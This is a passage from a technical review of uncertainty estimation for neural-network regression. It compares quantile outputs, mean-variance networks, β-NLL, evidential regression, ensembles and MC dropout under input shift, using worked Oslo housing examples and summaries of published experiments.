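At $\tau=0.95$, each sale above the output $q$ pushes it up with a weight of 0.95, and each sale below pushes it down with a weight of 0.05. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar flats sold for more than $q$. The upward push is 95 and the downward push is 45, so $q$ rises. The pushes balance at 47.5 each when 50 flats lie above $q$, which is then the 95th percentile. A second output trained at $\tau=0.05$ gives the lower end of a 90% interval. The two losses add up to the interval score divided by 20, so a quantile network minimises that score directly.

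Quantile regression does not assume a Gaussian distribution, and the upper end of its interval can lie further from the middle than the lower end, which would suit prices with a long upper tail. But the fit still depends only on how many training targets fell above and below each output. Conformalised quantile regression starts from the same outputs, then moves both ends of the interval using errors on held-out data.

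### What happens outside the training range

When training and test inputs overlap, a learned variance may be enough. In the bank example, a network with the right variance at every size would cover 90% of prices on any mix of small and large flats, and it could learn that variance from the training table, which contains residuals from both.

There are no training residuals for a 500 m² penthouse. The loss is an average over training examples, so it would be the same whatever variance the network predicted for the penthouse. That prediction depends on the architecture and on where training happened to leave the weights.

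In a network of rectified linear units, each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The whole network is then a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Far enough out along any straight line, no unit switches on or off any more, and every output changes linearly with distance. If the log variance changes by $k$ per unit of input, the standard deviation $d$ units past the edge is

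$$\sigma(d) = \sigma(0)\,e^{kd/2}$$

With $k=-1$, $\sigma$ is 0.14 times its edge value four units out and 0.007 times after ten. With $k=+1$, it is 7.4 times the edge value after four units and 148 times after ten. Neither slope depends on how wrong the mean is. If prices become less predictable with size near the top of the training range, the network may extend that trend and give the penthouse a wide interval. The width would come from extrapolating the noise trend, even though it would look like appropriate caution. A dataset with the opposite trend would lead to a very narrow interval, despite the same lack of data.

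The softplus version shrinks almost as fast when its raw output falls, but grows more slowly when the raw output rises. The variance then grows in proportion to distance, so $\sigma$ grows only with the square root of distance. If the true relation continues as a straight line with a different slope from the network's, the error grows in proportion to distance. Going a hundred times further out multiplies the error by about 100 and $\sigma$ by about 10, so $\sigma$ eventually becomes too small for the error even when the variance is rising.

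Quantile outputs also become straight lines, and the two lines may cross. Suppose the interval between the 5th and 95th percentiles is 1.32 million kroner wide at 343 m², the largest size in the table, and narrows by 10,000 kroner per extra square metre. The lines then meet at 475 m², and for the 500 m² penthouse the predicted 95th percentile is below the 5th.

To illustrate the problem, Detlefsen and colleagues trained a network on a wavy curve whose noise increases with the input, using inputs from 0 to 10. Within that range, the network's mean output fit the curve almost perfectly, but its variance output was significantly too small. The variance did not increase outside the range, even though the mean predictions there were poor.

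Their remedy is to build the missing behaviour into the network. They keep a set of points that represent the training data, and measure the distance $\delta$ from a new input to the nearest one. The reported variance is then

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \big(1-\nu(\delta)\big)\,\sigma^2_\theta(x) + \nu(\delta)\,\eta$$

where $\sigma^2_\theta$ is the learned variance, $\eta$ is a value chosen in advance, and $\nu$ rises from about 0.001 at zero distance towards 1 far away. The representative points and the speed of the change are learned during training. This imitates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty returns to a preset level away from the data.

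Detlefsen and colleagues report that, on the toy curve, only their method captured the increasing noise, avoided underestimating it within the data and gave a high variance outside the data. The full method also includes changes to training and a heavier-tailed output distribution. It had the best test likelihood on 10 of 13 standard datasets, but with ordinary random splits. In separate tests of the components on four datasets, sampling neighbouring points during training and the output distribution helped most. Random splits barely test the extrapolation component, so the evidence for it under shift is the toy curve, which has one input.

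The choice of $\eta$ also limits the method. For the Oslo flats, a natural choice is the variance of all prices (a standard deviation of 1.84 million kroner). The 90% interval for a remote input then extends about 3 million either side of the predicted mean. If the network predicts 4 million for the penthouse and it sells for 24 million, the error is still almost 11 standard deviations. Reverting to a fixed variance prevents the spread from collapsing, but the predicted mean can keep moving away along its straight line. Measuring distance also doesn't detect a change in the relation between inputs and target when the inputs look familiar, as in the air-quality data.

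### Faults that come before any shift

A mean-variance network may have poor uncertainty estimates even on data like its training set. One cause is that the gradient for the mean divides the error by the predicted variance, $\sigma^2$. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine curve of amplitude 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. After ten million updates on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), it still had not fitted the whole curve, whereas a network trained on squared error reached the best fit in about 100,000 updates.

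The network first fits roughly the best straight line and sets its variance to match the large residuals. When it begins to follow the curve in one region, the errors there fall, the variance falls with them, and the region gets more weight in later updates. The variance is about 0.08 where the predicted mean is still flat and 0.0001 where the fit is good. Each unit of error in the well-fitted region therefore has about 800 times the influence on training, and the fit elsewhere almost stops improving.

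The resulting variance matches the size of the errors, so coverage may be fine, but it is misleading because the errors come from a failure to learn rather than from noise. Kendall and Gal had seen the same weighting as an advantage, because it lets a network discount outliers. That argument works if the high variance comes from noise. In a simulated task of predicting how an object slides, Seitzer and colleagues found that the discounted examples were the most important, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions. If such cases became more common after deployment, RMSE would rise even though the true relation had not changed.

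Their β-NLL multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lfloor\sigma_i^{2\beta}\big\rfloor\left[\tfrac12\log\sigma_i^2+\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

The brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ mean that training treats the factor as a constant. The mean's error now has weight $1/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary NLL, and $\beta=1$ trains the mean exactly as squared error would. At $\beta=0.5$, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, the ratio of 800 in the sine example falls to 28.

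On the sliding-object task, $\beta=0.5$ cut RMSE from 0.0192 to 0.0064 and also improved the likelihood. Accuracy also improved on most of 12 standard tabular datasets, though training with plain squared error was still best or statistically tied for best on all 12. On depth estimation from indoor photographs, $\beta=0.5$ lowered RMSE slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the average log-likelihood worsened from −4.52 to −7.50. All these comparisons used ordinary test data, without an input shift. β-NLL changes how much each training point counts, so it adds no constraint on the variance where there are no training points.

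*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) questions how common the fitting problem is. Their mean-variance networks usually predicted the mean well if training continued until the mean had converged. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the validation NLL was best, which can be too early for the mean. Early stopping cannot explain the sine example, where training ran for ten million updates. But Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks and higher learning rates tended to help, and Jordahn and colleagues used large modern networks, so both results may hold for the models tested.

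Jordahn and colleagues did find one fault, variance overfitting. A large network can fit every training target almost exactly, including the noise. With the residuals near zero, the gradient for the variance becomes $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is always positive, so each step lowers the variance and makes the next gradient larger. The network will still make errors on new sales from the same market, so it is overconfident even before the inputs shift. The shrunken variances often still ranked the predictions correctly, and multiplying them all by one constant, fitted on held-out data, restored the scale.

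Their own method avoids fitting the variance on the training set at all. They train an ordinary network for the mean, freeze it, and then fit a simple variance function to its errors on held-out examples. The inputs to this function are the network's internal representations $z^l$ at layers $l$:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \text{softplus}\Big(\sum_l W_l^{\top}z^l(x)\Big)$$

The intermediate layers matter because the last layer may have discarded information that does not affect the mean. If one input determines the expected price and another determines only how unpredictable the price is, training a network to predict the mean does not encourage it to retain the second input. The preferred version of the method fits a separate variance at each layer and averages the resulting Gaussians, which share the same mean.

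On a dataset of small molecules, this method gave a better NLL than jointly trained networks for most properties, and for one property as few as 200 held-out molecules were enough. On California house prices, β-NLL did better, at 0.434 against 0.519. The method leaves the mean predictions unchanged by construction.

Jordahn and colleagues tested a shift only as a detection task. They applied the trained models to 10,000 molecules from another collection and measured how well the variance separated new molecules from familiar ones. The score is the probability that a random new molecule gets a higher variance than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The post-hoc variance scored higher than an ordinary mean-variance network's variance on five of the ten properties and lower on the other five.

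In those results, the method clearly improved the NLL on familiar molecules for four closely related energy properties, but it was worse at recognising new molecules. For one property, the NLL improved from −2.93 to −3.46 while the detection score fell from 0.91 to 0.71. The test did not show whether the variances for new molecules were even roughly the right size. Held-out errors correct for overfitting, but they come from the same population as the training data.

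Results can also vary widely between runs. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes, on six datasets. On a robot-arm dataset with 500 training examples, the CRPS of a single mean-variance network typically differed from the 50-run average by 40%, and only 14% of runs came within 10% of that average. On bicycle rentals in Seoul, with 100 examples, the typical difference was 94%. For MC dropout, the typical difference stayed below 10% on the robot-arm data and below 20% on the bicycle data.

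More data did not always reduce the variation, which peaked at an intermediate dataset size on several real datasets. Ensembles of five mean-variance networks had similar peaks. Each repetition also drew a new training set, so the figures reflect both the random start and the sample, and a fixed dataset might give smaller differences. β-NLL removed the peaks on the three datasets where Zhan and colleagues tried it, but ten restarts or longer training on the robot-arm data did not. The test sets came from the same data as the training sets, but the result is still a reason to distrust any comparison under shift that trains each mean-variance network once on a small dataset, because variation from the random start and the sample could easily exceed the difference between methods.

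### What heavier tails change

Some networks replace the Gaussian with a distribution that gives large errors more probability, such as the Laplace or Student's t-distribution. The Laplace distribution has a scale $s$ in place of the standard deviation, and its NLL, $\log(2s)+|y-\mu|/s$, grows linearly with the absolute error instead of quadratically. The Student's t NLL grows only logarithmically for very large errors.

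Training with a Laplace likelihood instead of a Gaussian one makes a network less sensitive to bad labels. Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (*Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, 2022) added outliers to the training targets of a noisy sine curve. The mean predictions of a Gaussian network and of an ensemble broke down once outliers reached 10% of the data, while the Laplace network's predictions and intervals held up best. The experiment did not test a shift in the inputs.

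Under a shift, heavier tails can improve the NLL without improving the intervals. A Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has a 90% interval of ±1.63, almost the same as the Gaussian's ±1.645. If RMSE triples and the predicted standard deviation doesn't change, coverage falls to about 41% with the Laplace and 42% with the Gaussian. The 99% intervals differ more, at ±3.26 for the Laplace and ±2.58 for the Gaussian. But a single error of 50 standard deviations adds about 1,250 to the total Gaussian NLL and only 71 to the Laplace NLL. A comparison based on NLL alone could therefore make the Laplace network look much more reliable after a shift, even though its 90% intervals miss about as often.

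Nair and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs by training depth-estimation networks on indoor images, with simulated sensor faults in the labels, and then giving them outdoor driving scenes. Only the Laplace network's uncertainty clearly separated the indoor images from the outdoor ones. As with the molecules, this test measures detection, not coverage, and the result is for networks trained on faulty labels.

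### Evidential regression

The methods so far output one spread, which cannot distinguish noise from ignorance. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, claim to get both from a single network in one pass, without training on unfamiliar examples. The network does not output a mean and variance directly. It outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a distribution over possible means and variances:

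$$\mu\sim\mathcal{N}(\gamma,\sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

Here $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse-gamma distribution, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the exponent in β-NLL. The prediction is $\gamma$. The aleatoric variance is the expected value of $\sigma^2$, which equals $\beta/(\alpha-1)$. The epistemic variance is the variance of $\mu$, which equals the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$.

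The value $\nu$ acts as the number of imaginary observations supporting the mean. If a network assigns $\nu=4$ to every input, its epistemic variance is always one quarter of the noise variance. Averaging over all possible means and variances gives a Student's t predictive distribution with $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom, centre $\gamma$ and squared scale $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$.

Training minimises the NLL of this t-distribution plus a penalty, $\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$, which discourages the network from assigning high evidence to wrong predictions. $\lambda$ needs tuning. Amini and colleagues report overconfidence at $\lambda=0$ and inflated uncertainty when $\lambda$ is too large.

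When the network was trained on a cubic curve with inputs between −4 and 4 and tested between −6 and 6, its epistemic uncertainty grew outside the training range. On nine standard datasets without a shift, the method's NLL was the best or statistically tied for best. A prediction took about one millisecond, compared with three to four for dropout or an ensemble with five samples.

The network also outputs $\nu$, and the penalty applies only at training points, so nothing forces $\nu$ to fall beyond them. If $\nu$ falls linearly there, the epistemic uncertainty grows, as on the cubic curve, but if it rises, the network outputs more evidence for inputs further from the data.

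Even within the training data, the loss does not determine the split between the two uncertainties. The t-distribution depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so different pairs can give the same predictive distribution. With $\alpha=3$, for example:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | $2\nu+\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 11 |
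| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 3.5 |

Both rows fit every sale equally well, but the first attributes most of the uncertainty to noise and the second to ignorance. The penalty is lower for the second row whenever there is any prediction error, as there always is with noisy data. Minimising the penalty fully would send $\nu$ and $\beta$ to zero together, and the network would then report all of its uncertainty as epistemic, however many similar flats it had trained on.

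According to *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Meinert and colleagues showed that the method's objective has a degenerate distribution as its optimum, and suggested that the method's practical success is probably an artefact of optimisation. The paper's own theory does not cover Amini and colleagues' loss, but the paper finds a shared fault in two other evidential approaches to regression.

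The criticism applies more to the epistemic output than to the total uncertainty. Training still fits the t-distribution to the observed prices, so intervals on familiar data can be good. Even as an artefact of training, the epistemic output could be useful if training reliably stopped with $\nu$ high near the data and low elsewhere, but that would have to be shown for each kind of network and shift. On images, Amini and colleagues report that their uncertainty estimates are robust on unfamiliar inputs, but in the indoor-to-outdoor test by Nair and colleagues, the evidential network separated the two sets least. The contaminated labels in that test may have contributed to this result.

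Later variants change the loss or the output without removing the ambiguity. *DeepUQ* (2024) uses a version that divides the error in the penalty by the width of the t-distribution, so the penalty doesn't depend on whether prices are in kroner or millions of kroner. But the two rows of the table have the same width, so the penalty is still lower for the second. *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2023) trains a single network to output the same four parameters for a quantile. Its evidence is also learned only at the training inputs, so no data determine it elsewhere.

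## Ensembles and dropout

The disagreement between several networks' predictions provides a kind of uncertainty estimate that a single mean-variance network lacks, and it can be computed at any input. A deep ensemble trains its networks separately from different random initial weights. MC dropout imitates an ensemble with one network by switching off random units, and BatchEnsemble trains several members that share most of their weights.

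### Combining the members

Suppose $M$ networks each predict a Gaussian for input $x$, with means $\mu_m(x)$ and variances $\sigma_m^2(x)$. If every network gets equal weight, the combined distribution has mean $\mu_*(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\mu_m(x)$ and variance

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

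The total variance is the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The combined distribution can have several peaks, but *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) approximates it with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Later work usually does the same.

Here is the rule for five networks valuing an ordinary Oslo flat and the 500 m² penthouse, in millions of kroner:

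| | 62 m² flat | 500 m² penthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 3.90, 3.95, 4.00, 4.05, 4.10 | 14, 17, 18, 20, 21 |
| Each member's standard deviation | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Mean of the variances | 0.16 | 1 |
| Variance of the means | 0.005 | 6 |
| Total variance | 0.165 | 7 |
| 90% interval | 3.33 to 4.67 | 13.6 to 22.4 |

The ensemble's interval is almost the same as a single network's for the ordinary flat, but 2.6 times as wide for the penthouse. Nearly all the extra width comes from disagreement among the ensemble's networks.

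Five members give only a rough estimate of that disagreement. If their means were independent draws from a Gaussian, the estimated variance would typically be off by about 60% of the true value. Part of that error is bias, because dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$ makes the estimate 20% too small on average.

### What disagreement measures

Where the training table has many sales, training moves every network's predictions towards the same prices. Beyond 343 m², the size of the largest flat in the table, there are no sales to constrain the predictions, and each network extends its own straight line. If the networks agree at 343 m² and their slopes beyond it have a standard deviation of 15,600 kroner per square metre, their predictions at 500 m² have a standard deviation of 2.45 million kroner, as in the table. This standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance beyond 343 m², so, unlike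 the spread from a softplus variance output, it can grow as fast as an error that also increases linearly.

But growing at the right rate is not the same as having the right size. For any sale price $y$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-y)^2 = (\mu_*-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The left side is the members' average squared error, and the last term is their disagreement. So the disagreement equals the amount by which averaging reduced the squared error. If the penthouse sells for 24 million, the members' squared errors average 42, the ensemble's squared error is 36 and the disagreement is 6. The 36 cannot be inferred from the members' predictions, and the sale price is above the top of the interval.

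If the members' own variances correctly describe the noise, the ensemble is calibrated only when the members' disagreement equals, on average, the squared distance between the ensemble's mean and the true function. By the same identity, averaging would then have to halve the members' squared error around that function, and nothing in the training ensures that it does.

The networks have the same architecture and training data, so they share part of their error. If price per square metre falls with size among ordinary flats but penthouses sell at a premium, all five networks may extend the falling trend to penthouses and predict too low a price. Their disagreement would then understate the error. If the members' errors were independent and averaged zero, the mean of five would have a fifth of a member's squared error, and the disagreement would overstate the mean's squared error by a factor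 of four. Disagreement also tends to stay low when the relation between inputs and target changes for familiar inputs, as in the air-quality data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles for uncertainty when the standard approach was approximate Bayesian networks, which treat the weights as uncertain. They claimed that ensembles matched or beat these networks with few changes to ordinary training and also gave higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They recommended five networks, each trained on the whole dataset with its own random starting weights and random ordering of the examples. Training each network on a random resample of the data instead made the results worse. They noted that such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

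"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" tests regression away from the data on a cubic curve with 20 noisy training examples. Ensembles of mean-variance networks gave better uncertainty estimates than the scatter of networks trained only on squared error, and combining networks helped most far from the examples. The networks disagreed more there, as they should, but a test on one curve with one input does not establish that the amount of disagreement is right on real data.

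### MC dropout as an ensemble

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting by setting each unit to zero with probability $p$ at every training step. MC dropout keeps doing this at prediction time. Each pass through the network uses a different random set of units, so it acts as another ensemble member, and the same variance formula applies with passes in place of networks. If the network has no variance output, the aleatoric term is missing and the predicted variance includes only the scatter between passes.

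The scatter depends directly on $p$. Take the last layer of a network, where units with activations $h_i$ feed the mean through weights $w_i$. Dropout removes each unit with probability $p$ and divides the remaining ones by $1-p$ to keep the average unchanged. The variance between passes is then

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\mu(x)\big) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2\,h_i(x)^2$$

The factor in front is 0.11 for $p=0.1$, 0.25 for $p=0.2$ and 1 for $p=0.5$. With the same weights, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the standard deviation. Retraining at the new rate would also change the weights, so the actual change could be different. The number of training examples affects the weights but does not appear in the formula. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly object that a sensible approximation to Bayesian uncertainty has to depend on the training data, and a dropout rate fixed in advance does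 not. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the rate also controls how strongly dropout limits overfitting. Choosing the rate for accuracy therefore also affects the size of the uncertainty.

The formula also shows why dropout can miss a gap in the training data. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, each $h_i^2$ is a convex function along any straight line through the inputs, and so is their weighted sum. A convex function reaches its maximum over an interval at one of the ends, so the scatter for a flat in the middle of Sentrum, where there are no sales, cannot exceed the larger of the values at the two edges of the gap. This argument doesn't cover deeper networks. Beyond the training range, the activations grow with distance, and so does the scatter.

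According to Gillis and Trappenberg, separately trained networks tend to reach different solutions, whereas dropout samples stay close to a single solution and are highly correlated. Averaging dropout samples therefore removes less error than averaging separate networks.

Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, show how narrow dropout intervals can be when the network doesn't also output a variance. They predicted forest biomass from satellite data in a region of Colombia and tested on map tiles separated from the training tiles by a buffer. Their dropout network used a dropout rate of 0.2 and 100 passes. Its point predictions were almost as accurate as the best model's, but only 26% of the measurements fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 53% within two. A correct Gaussian would give 68% and 95%. In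 four other regions, including Maine and Hokkaido, between 24% and 28% of the measurements fell within one standard deviation.

Young and Keshav explain that disagreement between models is not a prediction interval, because models can agree closely on the average biomass of a place where individual measurements vary widely. Leaving out that variation could account for most of the undercoverage, so these figures don't show how much the move to new tiles contributed. In the same study, an ensemble of mean-variance networks did better than dropout but was still overconfident.

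### Sharing weights between members

A deep ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the training, memory and prediction time of one. BatchEnsemble cuts this by giving all members one shared weight matrix $W$ per layer. Each member $k$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_k$ and $s_k$, and uses the weights

$$W_k = W\odot(r_k s_k^{\top})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In effect, $r_k$ rescales the layer's inputs and $s_k$ rescales its outputs. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 weights, but another member adds only 64 numbers, or 96 with its own offsets. All members train together, and the shared matrix receives the sum of their gradients.

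That shared training may leave the members too similar. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a 2026 study of image classifiers in which BatchEnsemble members computed nearly the same function and were poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found no such weakness on tabular and time-series data. They suggest that image networks already reuse the same weights across the picture, which leaves BatchEnsemble little room to make its members differ. They concede that this does not explain why BatchEnsemble also did badly with an ordinary feedforward network on handwritten digits.

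### Removing the tails of the inputs

Blørstad and colleagues tested an input shift on two datasets, one of house prices in 20,640 California districts and one of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. For each dataset, they fitted a simple linear-type model to find the two most influential numerical inputs. They then moved every example in the lowest or highest 2.5% of either input from the training set to the test set.

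If the two inputs are independent, $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%, of all examples are in a tail of at least one input. The test set contained about 20% of the data and was filled out with ordinary examples, so about half of the "shifted" test set is not shifted.

Blørstad and colleagues compared a deep ensemble and a BatchEnsemble, each with ten members, with MC dropout at a rate of 0.1 and a single mean-variance network. All used two hidden layers of 32 units. The California results, averaged over five runs with the data scaled to run from 0 to 1, were:

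| Method | RMSE, ordinary → shifted | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.010 → 0.031 | 0.001 → 0.386 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.012 → 0.038 | 0.001 → 0.073 |
| MC dropout | 0.10 → 0.54 | 0.011 → 0.050 | 0.013 → 0.176 |
| Single network | 0.10 → 0.54 | 0.011 → 0.044 | none |

The ensembles stayed much more accurate, and the deep ensemble's epistemic variance rose several hundredfold. These results are connected because the members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the members' disagreement. The deep ensemble's mean squared error under shift was $0.18^2$, or about 0.03. Adding the disagreement of 0.386 gives an average squared error of about 0.42 for its members, which corresponds to an RMSE of 0.65, similar to the single network's 0.54. The separate networks extrapolated badly in different directions,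 and averaging removed more than 90% of their squared error.

The ensembles' uncertainty did not shrink along with their error. The deep ensemble's total variance was 0.417, about 13 times its mean squared error, and BatchEnsemble's was more than three times its own. The single network underestimated its error, with a variance of 0.044 against a mean squared error of 0.29. MC dropout's average variance of 0.226 was closest to its mean squared error of 0.29, but its predictions were three times less accurate than the ensembles'.

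A few extreme districts may dominate all these averages. If the ordinary half of the test set still had an RMSE of 0.10, the single network's RMSE on the tail half was about 0.76. The target only runs from 0 to 1, so some predictions were probably far outside the range of actual prices.

BatchEnsemble's mean was as accurate as the deep ensemble's, although its members disagreed only a fifth as much. The same identity implies that its members had an RMSE of about 0.32, well below that of separately trained networks. The lower disagreement is therefore not necessarily a weakness here, because the members' individual errors were also smaller. BatchEnsemble used 3,704 parameters, compared with 14,100 for the deep ensemble.

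On the diabetes data, RMSE stayed about the same after the shift for every method. Removing the tails of two inputs doesn't necessarily make prediction harder, particularly where noise dominates, and the noise variance here was about 0.026. In effect, only the California data tested how the methods respond to a harmful shift. The deep ensemble's epistemic variance on the diabetes data went from below 0.001 to 0.001, while MC dropout's went from 0.027 to 0.029. Predictions from ten separately trained networks barely differed for the same patients, so the dropout figures seem to reflect the method more than a shortage of data.

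### The best calibration score with a worse likelihood

On California, the single network had the best calibration scores both before and after the shift, while the deep ensemble had the best NLL in both cases. Before the shift, every method's intervals were too wide. Blørstad and colleagues point out that the methods with an epistemic term added more variance to a spread that was already too large. The single network has no epistemic term, so it was the least miscalibrated.

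After the shift, a network's calibration score could stay good because intervals that are too wide for some inputs offset intervals that are too narrow for others. Suppose its 90% intervals contain 95% of prices in the ordinary half of the test set and 85% in the tail half. Its overall coverage is then 90%. An ensemble that covers 95% of prices in the ordinary half and 99% in the tail half has an overall coverage of 97% and a worse calibration score, although it is overconfident in neither half.

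Coverage also counts every miss equally, regardless of size. In this example, 7.5% of all test districts are tail districts that the single network's intervals miss. If each of those errors is ten times the network's predicted standard deviation, it adds 50 to that district's NLL, and together the misses raise the average NLL by 3.75. The coverages in the example are invented because the published results don't separate the two halves. However, an RMSE of 0.54 with an average variance of 0.044 suggests errors of this kind. Scoring the tail districts separately would show whether they occur.

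The ensembles also did better at ranking predictions by uncertainty. When Blørstad and colleagues kept only the predictions with the lowest uncertainty, the two ensembles had lower errors than dropout or the single network on ordinary data, and results were similar under shift. A bank that sends its most uncertain cases to a valuer could therefore prefer the deep ensemble, even though its intervals are too wide.

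### When the members barely disagree

In California, the networks' predictions diverged strongly once the inputs left the training range. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found much less disagreement in networks that work on graphs, such as roads joined at junctions or atoms joined by bonds. They trained ensembles of five message-passing networks on eight datasets, four of them for regression. Each layer of a message-passing network updates the numbers stored at a node by combining them with those of its neighbours.

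The ensemble estimated uncertainty poorly when filling in missing traffic speeds on a road network. Its RMSE was 13.6, better than the 16.4 from predicting the average speed everywhere, but its NLL was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 from using the same Gaussian at every location. A single network had an NLL of 2.51, so ensembling barely reduced the overconfidence. A Bayesian version of the network reached 1.32, and a Gaussian process designed for graphs reached 0.98.

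On the other three regression datasets, the ensembles did improve the NLL. Vieira and colleagues tested where the improvement came from by pairing the ensemble's mean with the variance of one randomly chosen member. This keeps the better point predictions but discards the disagreement among members. On the molecules and on Artnetviews, a large dataset with one target per node, the pairing achieved nearly all of the full ensemble's gain. On Chameleon, where neighbouring nodes tend to differ, it achieved somewhat less of the gain.

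The constant-variance formula for NLL gives a similar answer. If the spread is rescaled to match the errors, a fall in RMSE lowers the NLL by the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new RMSE:

| Dataset | RMSE, single → ensemble | NLL, single → ensemble | Fall in NLL | Fall expected from RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artnetviews | 1.113 → 1.086 | 0.993 → 0.958 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Chameleon | 1.215 → 1.132 | 0.868 → 0.749 | 0.119 | 0.071 |
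| Molecules | 0.384 → 0.362 | 0.833 → 0.803 | 0.030 | 0.059 |

On the molecules, the NLL improved less than it should have given the better accuracy. The ensemble's miscalibration was also slightly higher than the single network's, and on Chameleon it was nearly double. An ensemble usually has smaller errors and a larger total variance than its members, and both raise coverage. If calibration gets worse, the single network's intervals were probably already too wide. On Artnetviews, by contrast, the ensemble cut the miscalibration score from 0.033 to 0.009.

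Vieira and colleagues call the lack of disagreement between ensemble members "epistemic collapse". On every regression dataset, the variance of the members' predicted means was well below the average of their predicted variances. They also averaged the members' weights into one network, which generally performed worse than a single member. Averaging nearly identical weights should have been harmless, so the members had apparently learned different weights that computed nearly the same function. Using ten members instead of five changed little.

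Vieira and colleagues created a covariate shift by training on the nodes whose neighbours are least densely connected to one another and testing on those whose neighbours are most densely connected. On Artnetviews, the share of variance explained by the ensemble fell from 0.60 to 0.36. The ensemble's members agreed with one another even though their errors had grown, and the ensemble assigned less than 3% more likelihood to the test targets than a single network did, a smaller gain than on ordinary data.

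### Why smooth predictions limit disagreement

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation for tasks with a target at each node. At the training nodes, each member's predictions are close to the ensemble mean, because every member fits the known targets. If message passing makes predictions similar at neighbouring nodes, a member's deviation from the mean can change only a little from one node to the next, so it stays small except at nodes that are poorly connected to the training nodes.

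They measure smoothness by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences in prediction across all edges of the graph. Let $\rho$ be an upper limit on the members' expected energy and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ the lowest energy that any set of predictions can have while fitting the training targets. If every member fits those targets exactly, then

$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

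where $V_{\text{epi}}$ is the epistemic variance summed over all nodes, and $\lambda_U$ measures how well the graph connects the other nodes to the training nodes. The proof first splits the members' expected energy into the energy of their mean prediction and the energy of their deviations. The mean prediction also fits the training targets, so its energy is at least $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, which leaves at most $\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ for the deviations. Dividing by $\lambda_U$ converts this limit on differences between neighbours into a limit on the size of the deviations. The full theorem adds a term for imperfect fits.

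For example, a road might have four sensors in a row, with known speeds of 50 and 53 km/h at the two ends. The smoothest fit rises by 1 km/h per step, so $\mathcal{E}_{\min}=1^2+1^2+1^2=3$. If the ensemble members' energy averages at most 3.5, the spare energy is at most 0.5. Here $\lambda_U=1$, so the variances at the two middle sensors sum to at most 0.5. On a dead-end road with one known sensor followed by two unknown ones, $\lambda_U$ is only 0.38, so the same spare energy allows a total variance of up to 1.3.

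The theorem assumes that trained networks have little spare energy. Vieira and colleagues support this assumption with earlier results on how message passing smooths a network's internal values, but those results depend on the size of the trained weights. The bound also does not account for how training selects among the allowed functions, and in this form it does not apply to the molecules, because each target there belongs to a whole graph.

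### Beyond message-passing networks

The explanation does not apply to an ordinary feedforward network, which has no built-in tendency to predict similar values at connected nodes. Vieira and colleagues trained feedforward and message-passing networks on a chain of 100 nodes with a few known targets. Between the known nodes, the feedforward networks' predictions differed substantially from one another, while those of deep message-passing networks barely differed. The researchers expect the result for graph transformers, which can learn which nodes to combine, to depend on whether training produces smooth predictions.

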